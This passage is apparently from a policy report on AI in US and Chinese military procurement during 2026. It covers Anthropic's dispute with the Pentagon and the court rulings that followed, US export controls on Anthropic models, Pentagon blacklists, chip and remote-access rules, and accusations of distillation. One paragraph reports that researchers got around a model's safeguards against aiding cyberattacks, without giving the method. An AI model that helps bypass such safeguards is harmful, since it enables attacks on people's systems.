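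The employees were right about where the technology would lead, but their protest changed Google much more than it changed Maven. Other contractors took over, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, built what is now the Maven Smart System. American forces used the system, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, against Iran in 2026, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies article cited by Asia Times. It reportedly helped them identify and strike 1,000 targets within 24 hours, though that figure doesn't measure how much Claude contributed.

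### How the companies came back

Google never left defence entirely, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Two senior executives justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership and saying that "democracies should lead in AI development". The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law, but they don't rule out any type of product.

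OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it dropped that ban but kept one on developing weapons. That December it agreed to work with Anduril, an arms maker, on defences against drones. Meta opened its Llama models to the American military in November 2024, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on one of them.

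Anthropic began working with the government early, despite its reputation for caution. In 2024 it changed its rules so that government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and it joined Palantir and Amazon to offer the model on classified networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that it was the first frontier company to offer its models on those networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers.

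In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype development agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Agreements of this type let the Pentagon skip many of its normal purchasing rules. It committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, more than the recorded value of all the PLA contracts in the Georgetown study, but the Pentagon might spend less than that, and the study left out secret contracts.

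The companies supply versions of their general-purpose models, the computing to run them and engineers who adapt them to military work. According to a Congressional Research Service report from April 2026, which Asia Times summarises, Claude became the Pentagon's most widely deployed frontier model. Its uses included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and American forces used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report found no public evidence on whether the Pentagon had put frontier AI into fully autonomous weapons.

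A company that supplies a closed AI model can write limits on its use into the contract and train the model to refuse certain requests, whereas a company that sells a missile has little say over what the buyer targets. The Pentagon had never accepted such limits from a supplier when buying weapons or equipment, and in 2026 it decided not to accept them for AI either.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept that language.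 Amodei refused on the 26th.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take people out of targeting decisions, according to Fortune (2026). If so, a ban on both should have made little difference to it. But "lawful" covers more than many people would expect. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. An analyst could never read these records for millions of people, but an AI model could turn them into a profile of each person. Anthropic would call that mass surveillance, while a government lawyer might call it a lawful use of purchased data.

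The dispute over weapons was narrower. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable to control deadly weapons without a person in charge, though he did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He also supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence.

The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument. A commander needs to know before an operation that the software will work, and elected governments, not suppliers, are supposed to decide how a country fights. Even if a company had good reasons to refuse one use, it could refuse others without good reason.

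DW reported that military officials threatened to force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put government orders first. They also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger. Anthropic said in a statement that the Pentagon's new contract language had "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, according to Fortune (2026).

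### What the Pentagon did

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company would be labelled a supply-chain risk and said that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Officials usually apply the label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth made the decision formal on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

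American forces kept using Claude in the Iran campaign after Trump's order. The order allowed this by giving the Pentagon six months to switch. But the military can't have considered Claude an immediate danger if it kept using it during a war.

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, which sounded like the terms the Pentagon had just rejected. The passages it published were weaker. They allowed "all lawful purposes" and banned the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the government could loosen the limit on weapons by changing its own policy. After criticism from its staff and others, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately using its models for domestic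 surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted the company had rushed the deal.

OpenAI also relied on practical safeguards. It supplies the models only through the cloud, controls their safety systems and has security-cleared staff working on the project. These safeguards could stop a forbidden use even if the contract failed to, provided OpenAI is willing to use them against its customer.

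xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard before Anthropic's deadline. In April 2026 news organisations reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly said that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. Hegseth therefore got roughly the terms he wanted from all three rivals.

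### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The broader case went to Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, who temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order that month. In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that the government had acted illegally. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising them. She found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the ruling allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not to order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it.

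The government's lawyers had told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. This is true and a good reason for an army to be careful with AI. But it applies equally to the models of OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it can't explain why only Anthropic got the label.

On 25 September, a month after the first court's ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result. It ruled 2–1 that a 2018 law on supply-chain security allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude. The majority cited Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation that was under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).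 Amodei had said in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, so the two accounts either conflict or concern different events.

The majority also rejected the free-speech argument. It found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic supports more regulation of AI. Lin had concluded from much the same events that Anthropic was being punished for criticism. The majority's reading explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it explains much less well why Hegseth tried to cut off Anthropic's unrelated business with contractors. Lin's ruling dealt with that attempt, and the two decisions are mostly compatible.

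Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

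A victory might come too late to restore Anthropic's military business. In September the Pentagon was about to finish moving all its classified AI work to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. No court has ordered the Pentagon to move the work back, and Lin expressly said it doesn't have to.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

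The government has power over AI companies even when it isn't their customer. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a voluntary system for examining new models. The director of the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' ability in cyber operations to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or pre-approval.

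Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone that evening. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

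The department acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official said the company had been unwilling to deal with the problem. Another official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem was urgent enough to justify the controls.

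The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department can privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

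Anthropic got the order lifted through private negotiation, not through a court. The department removed the controls on the evening of 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

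### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI decided how to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. On 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. The administration had finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner points out that the public therefore doesn't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

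Conner had made the longer argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though no single step amounts to licensing. A company can in theory decline, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is left-leaning and often critical of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes a "de facto" system of pre-approval. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

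According to an earlier article in Just Security, courts would immediately block mandatory licensing that had no plausible legal basis. That may be correct, but only if a company sues. Anthropic had strong reasons to distrust the government and was already fighting it in two courts, yet it complied within hours and settled in 19 days. A company that loses customers every day its best product is offline is better off settling quickly than suing, even if it has a strong case. The evidence for a licensing system is still fairly thin because it comes mainly from two companies in one summer, but it is strong evidence that the government can delay a model without a licensing law.

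### The two countries compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | The Pentagon invites offers, and companies also propose projects | PLA units publish tenders or approach suppliers they know, and companies also volunteer |
| How firms are paid | Prototype agreements with high ceilings, then larger contracts | Mostly small contracts for private firms, plus subsidies and state investment |
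| Whether they can refuse | Yes, openly, but the government may retaliate | Usually, by not bidding or by giving a routine excuse |
| Whether they can sue | Yes, and they sometimes win | Not over acts of national defence |
| What press and staff can reveal | Much about disputes, little about classified use | Some published tenders, while staff and reporters risk prosecution |
| What the state can compel | Priority for defence orders, help with surveillance, limits on exports and foreign users | Help for intelligence agencies, wartime use of property, and much else through informal pressure |

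The two countries are most alike in the first two rows of the table. Without needing an order, Robin Li invited the Chinese military to join his China Brain project, and Amodei offered Claude to American agencies. In both countries, an intermediary often deals with the military, as Palantir does for Claude and 100 Trust does for DeepSeek's models.

The United States and China differ most over lawsuits. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue many government bodies, but bars courts from hearing cases about state acts in national defence or foreign affairs. A Chinese company therefore has more legal protection against a decision by the Pentagon than against one by its own country's military. WuXi AppTec, for example, won a court order against its American designation within about three months.

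The American government can also compel companies in secret. In 2007 it ordered Yahoo to help with surveillance of foreign targets without individual warrants. Yahoo was able to challenge the order before a special intelligence court, but it lost and faced fines of $250,000 a day if it didn't comply. The public didn't learn until 2013 that the company was Yahoo. An American AI company that keeps its customers' conversations could receive similar orders, and the public might not hear about them for years.

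Staff can speak more freely in the United States, but they may lose their jobs for it. Google fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

### Whether the United States now practises its own fusion

The word "fusion" fits much of what the United States does. The CIA helped set up a venture-capital fund, In-Q-Tel, in 1999, long before China founded most of its fusion funds. In June 2025 the US Army made senior technology executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels. If a Baidu executive held a PLA rank, American officials would very probably cite it as proof of military-civil fusion. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

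Asia Times concludes that the United States and China are converging, because each now depends on private companies for military strength. On this view, the two are competing over which can use its companies "more effectively — and more legitimately". People who reject the comparison mostly emphasize legitimacy. They argue that American companies can negotiate their contracts, appeal to courts, and refuse publicly.

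The events of 2026 support part of that reply. Anthropic refused a direct demand from the defence secretary, published its reasons and remained in business. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not force the company to change its model. In November Anthropic released the model that now leads the main combined index. No Chinese AI company is known to have openly refused the PLA or to have beaten the government in court over such a refusal.

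Courts protected Anthropic much better in the slow dispute than in the fast one in June. In the slow dispute, Lin's first order came within weeks and probably saved much of the company's other business, but the Pentagon had almost replaced Claude before the appeals court ruled. In June, the models went offline and came back before any court had ruled. Contracts did not protect Anthropic for long either. It had the two restrictions in writing, and the Pentagon responded by demanding a new contract.

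Anthropic's refusal had even less effect on what the military could do, because OpenAI had an agreement by the end of the same day. As with Maven in 2018, the Pentagon lost a supplier but kept the capability. A public refusal can change the terms that other companies ask for, and OpenAI's added clause on surveillance suggests that Anthropic's refusal slightly did so. But a refusal can stop a military use only if every capable supplier refuses, and open-weight models would make even a unanimous refusal less effective.

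The United States therefore resembles China in how it mobilises companies, and since 2026 it has become more like China in how it treats a company that resists. American companies still have much more freedom to resist than Chinese ones. Anthropic used that freedom but lost most of its military business for doing so, which makes its experience weaker evidence for the American system.

### How companies use China as an argument

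American technology companies were using China to argue against regulation before the current wave of AI. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. AI companies have since used the same argument to ask for several things.

| Date | Company | What it wanted | How it brought in China |
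|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Scale AI, which prepares training data | More federal spending on AI | A newspaper advertisement told Trump that America "must win the AI war" |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Freedom to train on copyrighted work, and relief from state AI laws | Without access to such data, it warned, the race would be "effectively over" |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | No government approval before release | Altman told senators that approval would be "disastrous" for America's lead |
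| October 2025 | OpenAI | Tax credits for data centres, and much more electricity | It compared China's new power capacity with America's |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Continued defence work, on its own terms | Amodei spoke of defending the country from "autocratic adversaries like China" |

Amodei made the last of these remarks in an interview just after Trump's ban, according to Fortune (2026). Thirteen months after his Senate testimony, Altman accepted something close to the approval he had called disastrous. Analysts quickly used his old argument against it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that holding back American models could let Chinese companies win.

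An argument that benefits a company can still be true, and China does add far more generating capacity each year than the United States. But companies can use the race with China to support almost any request. OpenAI cited China when it asked for lighter rules. Anthropic has cited China to ask for tighter limits on chip exports, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, has cited China to ask for looser ones. Officials who accept that America must stay ahead still have to decide which measures would help, and the companies' answers tend to match their business interests.

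Few companies reject the idea of a race. The clearest exception is Microsoft, whose AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in November 2025 that his team rejected narratives about a race to AGI. He was objecting only to how the work is described, since Microsoft still sells AI to the Pentagon.

Employees have gone further. In the 2018 letter, Google employees argued that military work by Microsoft and Amazon didn't make such work any less risky for Google. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March over the company's Pentagon agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation, but she did not object to defence work as such. Amodei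 similarly accepted the race with China as a reason to arm the United States with AI, but not to use AI to monitor Americans.

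## Blacklists, chip controls and their effect on Chinese companies

The American government uses several lists and rules to keep money and technology from Chinese companies that might help the PLA. Journalists often confuse them, but they block different things, so a company on one list may not face the restrictions that come with another.

| Measure | Department | What it tries to block | What it still allows |
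|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H list | Pentagon | American defence money going to companies with ties to China's state or military | Ordinary trade, and buying the company's shares |
| Entity List | Commerce | American goods, software and technology going to a particular organisation | Buying the organisation's products or using its models |
| Chip controls | Commerce | The best AI chips, and the machines for making them, going to anyone in China | Weaker chips, and chips that China makes itself |
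| Remote-access rule | Commerce | Chinese companies renting the best chips in other countries | Renting small amounts of computing |
| Military-industrial companies list | Treasury | Americans trading a company's shares | Ordinary trade |

### The legal test for a "Chinese military company"

Congress created the 1260H list in the defence act for 2021. The defence secretary must publish it every year until the end of 2030 and give a reason for each company. In June 2026, however, his deputy made the decisions.

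To be put on the Pentagon's blacklist, a company must provide commercial services, or make or export something; operate in the United States, directly or indirectly; and have a tie to the Chinese state. The Pentagon can establish that tie by showing that the company belongs to, acts for or is affiliated with the PLA, the police, the intelligence services or certain civilian bodies, such as the industry ministry and the state-assets commission, SASAC. It can also show that the company is a "military-civil fusion contributor", for example because it holds a licence for military production or is located in a fusion enterprise zone.

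"Affiliated" is the broadest word in the test. Congress added it in December 2024 and defined it as "in close formal or informal association", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). Before then, the Pentagon needed a firmer tie under the first route, such as ownership or control.

The published reasons for listing a company can be odd. McFaul and Bresnick found that PLA units have asked by name for robotic dogs made by Unitree, a Hangzhou robot company. The Pentagon's Federal Register entry for Unitree cites indirect ties to SASAC and a "Little Giant" award, which the Chinese government gives to promising specialist firms, but doesn't mention the dogs. Tencent's entry is one sentence claiming an indirect affiliation with the PLA, which it doesn't describe.

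### What happens to a listed company

Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with companies on its 1260H list or firms they control. From 30 June 2027 it also can't buy a listed company's goods or services through another supplier. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military* (2026) notes that the 2027 ban exempts components, so a contractor could still sell the Pentagon a machine containing a listed company's battery. The Pentagon also may not do business with a company whose lobbyists also work for a listed one.

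The 1260H list does not freeze a company's assets or bar Americans from trading with it or owning its shares. Only the Treasury's list bans trading in shares. But a 2025 law requires the president to tell Congress within two years whether any company on the 1260H list also belongs on the Treasury's. Being added to the Treasury's list would affect Alibaba and Baidu, whose shares trade in New York, far more than losing access to Pentagon contracts, which they were unlikely to win.

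The indirect effects can be larger than the legal ones. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) notes that many multinational companies look for another supplier instead of working out what the law still allows. The Commerce Department has treated an earlier Pentagon list as a warning sign, according to Morrison Foerster, so an exporter may have to check whether a listed customer counts as a military user.

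### The lists of February and June 2026

On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new list that included Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, then withdrew it without explanation. Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reports that the list was up for minutes, while the WuXi court opinion puts it at roughly an hour. Trump was then expecting to visit Beijing in April, which may explain the withdrawal, but no official has confirmed this.

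The final list came out on 8 June, a few weeks after Trump met Xi in Beijing. It was nearly the same as the February version, except that it kept two large makers of memory chips, CXMT and YMTC, which the February version had apparently dropped. It named 188 companies. Of the 65 additions, 48 were subsidiaries of companies already on the list, and 17 were new names, including Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Unitree.

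The Pentagon removed ten companies from its list because it had decided that they did not operate in the United States. One was Glarun Technology, a radar maker in the CETC group, so removal does not show that a company lacks military ties. Absence from the list does not show this either, since the June list omits the PLA supplier 100 Trust, along with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and iFlytek.

### What the courts found

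Global Times' *AMEC removed from Pentagon blacklist through legal approach* reports that the Pentagon removed AMEC, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, from its blacklist after the company sued, and removed the investment firm IDG Capital at the same time. Judges in other cases had tended to side with the Pentagon, but in August 2026 it lost, at least partly, in three cases within two weeks.

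The first concerned WuXi AppTec, the drug-services company. The Pentagon believed that AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, held 5.32% of WuXi through a fund. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), 5.32% was actually the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. The fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company. The only evidence of a tie to the PLA was a drug study at a PLA hospital. A European drug company had applied to run the study, and a WuXi subsidiary was an outside laboratory.

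WuXi's customers had begun to cancel contracts within weeks of the listing, although nearly all of that business remained legal. The order blocking the designation still lets the Pentagon list WuXi again if it describes its evidence accurately. The errors show that a sentence in the Federal Register can be based on very little evidence, but not that the Pentagon's reasons for listing other companies are equally poor. WuXi saw the underlying report only because it sued.

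The drone maker DJI did less well in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). The appeals court accepted that DJI had received help from China's military planners, because a state agency had recognised it as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings subsidies. DJI won on only one point. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to the arms industry, and the lower court had supplied its own without reading the Pentagon's.

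Four days later the same judge wrote the opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). Hesai makes laser sensors for cars. The court held that the Pentagon must normally show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. DJI had lost on this point because it argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its business, which is hard to believe of the company that dominates the world drone market. Hesai argued that listed companies lose the right to compete for government contracts, which is plainly true. Any company that the Pentagon listed in June without notice can now make the same argument.

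Neither DJI nor Hesai left the list as a result. Alibaba also remains on it, although a judge ruled on 26 October that the Pentagon could not refuse contracts to companies for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba. The ruling had practical value because Alibaba had dismissed dozens of Washington lobbyists in June (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). YMTC, CXMT and two BYD subsidiaries have also sued.

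### The Entity List and the chip controls

A company on the Commerce Department's Entity List cannot receive American goods, software or technology unless the exporter gets a licence, which officials often refuse. The list has included Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime since 2019. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, which it accused of advancing China's military modernisation. Americans can still download Zhipu's models, because the list restricts only exports to the company.

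The chip controls apply to all of China, so officials don't have to identify military customers. Since 2022, the Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips, and it normally refuses licences for exports to China, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. It also restricts exports of the machines that make such chips, to keep China from producing its own. Robin Li's estimate that Chinese AI chips are two or three generations behind suggests that the controls have had some effect.

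American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip well above the earlier limits. Meanwhile, the Chinese government is also limiting the use of American chips, having told its AI laboratories to rely less on foreign ones.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company could use restricted Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in a Malaysian data centre and training a model there over the internet. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

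Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the main change is a licence requirement for advanced chips going into any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. There is an exception for qualifying American companies.

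The rule's effectiveness will depend on what counts as "significant" and on whether data centres can tell who their customers are. A Chinese company could use a local one to conceal its identity, as some chip buyers already do.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the export-control bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

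### The distillation accusations

Chip controls do much less to prevent distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This still takes chips, but far fewer than developing the same abilities from scratch.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

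Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is standard, and American companies use it to make small versions of their own large models. But the officials' defense doesn't address the accusation, which is about copying someone else's model against the owner's terms.

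Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because companies seldom publish what they train on. If the official is right, better checks on customers' accounts might slow Chinese laboratories more than another round of chip controls.

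### China's countermeasures

China responded to the June list within two weeks. It banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including two rare-earth companies, and barred its government bodies from buying the products of 46 American firms. Geopolitechs, which had put the odds of any retaliation at about 30%, calls the response largely symbolic. Most of the targets were defence companies that sold little to China, and the purchasing ban exempts goods that American-owned companies make in China.

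The draft export controls of 16 October could matter more. They cover 23 AI technologies, some of them related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

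Even simple licensing would be a change for companies like Moonshot and Z.ai, which compete by giving their models away. An official could delay or refuse the release of a new model's weights, which would disrupt the supply to American companies that rely on free Chinese models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), until the final version of the rules takes effect, exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance.

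### Whether the lists reach the PLA's suppliers

Most of the private suppliers in the Georgetown procurement study were not under American sanctions. Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* in *The Diplomat*, argues that this is a flaw in how the Entity List works. Officials look for companies with visible military ties, such as arms makers and surveillance firms, and miss small IT companies with no history in defence. If they find one, its owner can close it and register the same team under another name, which Huawei could not do.

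Finding these companies would be easier than restricting them effectively. Adding 100 Trust to the Entity List would cut it off from American technology, but its Huawei-based machines mostly don't use that technology. The PLA could also still download open-weight models, regardless of which companies were listed.

Sun also argues that the chip controls push private firms towards military work. Companies that can't get Nvidia chips depend on Huawei's, which the state favours, so they have more reason to prove their loyalty, and a PLA contract is a very visible way to do that. 100 Trust advertises its "domestically produced core components", which Sun treats as a signal to the government.

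This is plausible, but one company is not much evidence. China was already pressing state bodies to buy domestic computers before the 2022 chip controls, and any army would rather not depend on an enemy's hardware. 100 Trust might therefore have built the same machines without American controls. A better test would compare similar companies, some that lost access to Nvidia chips and some that didn't need them, and see which group bid for more military work afterwards.

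### Whether computing power limits the PLA

McFaul and Bresnick argue the opposite, for two reasons. First, the PLA uses models that companies such as DeepSeek trained, in many cases on American-designed chips, so anything that slows those companies should eventually slow the PLA. Second, the PLA wants the chips themselves. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which need an export licence, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. In July 2024 another unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

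Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips, has said that China's military "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. The documents show that the PLA does ask for them, though McFaul and Bresnick concede that they can't tell how many it uses.

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found in July 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. They paid about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 per chip. Regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised often handled the sales, and large mixed orders hid many of the chips. One buyer, a research institute under the industry ministry, bought four Nvidia A100s to manage communications.

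C4ADS treats the universities as a channel to the military, but its examples mostly show indirect ties. Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a state shipbuilder's design institute, wanted its chips to operate a container terminal remotely. The 56 chips, spread over several cities, could not train a model like DeepSeek's V3, whose final training run alone used 2,048 Nvidia chips. They could run such a model, however, and the PLA's published requests mostly involve running models.

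The difference between training a model and running it explains much of the disagreement. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is hard to hide and fairly easy to obstruct. Running a copy of the finished model may take a single server. American controls therefore can't do much about how a PLA unit uses today's models, but they can affect how good the next ones are and how many copies the PLA can run at once, if it ever wants thousands for cyber operations or drones.

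Some Chinese laboratories seem to be short of chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to training on Nvidia's. But Zhipu reportedly trains on Huawei chips, and it makes the best open-weight model for computer security nearly two years after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. The shortage has slowed Chinese companies but hasn't stopped them, and it's hard to say how much further along they would be with all the chips they wanted.

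The remote-access rule could have a larger effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. If each release still arrived about three months behind the closed frontier, Moonshot's lag just before the next release would grow from about nine months to fifteen. The longer lag could also affect the PLA, which has asked for Kimi among other models. But the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, and by early December the rule had been in force for only two weeks, too short for any new model to show its effect.

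## Whether believing in a race makes AI more dangerous

American officials use the need to stay ahead of China to justify chip controls, faster permits for data centres and lighter rules for AI companies. An exaggerated fear of a competitor would mostly waste money if AI were an ordinary product, but it could do much more harm if advanced AI is dangerous and takes time to make safe, because a company that feels hurried may skip some of the safety work. A simple mathematical model helps separate the effects of competition from the effects of what people believe about it.

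### A model of a race between teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses five quantities to model several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
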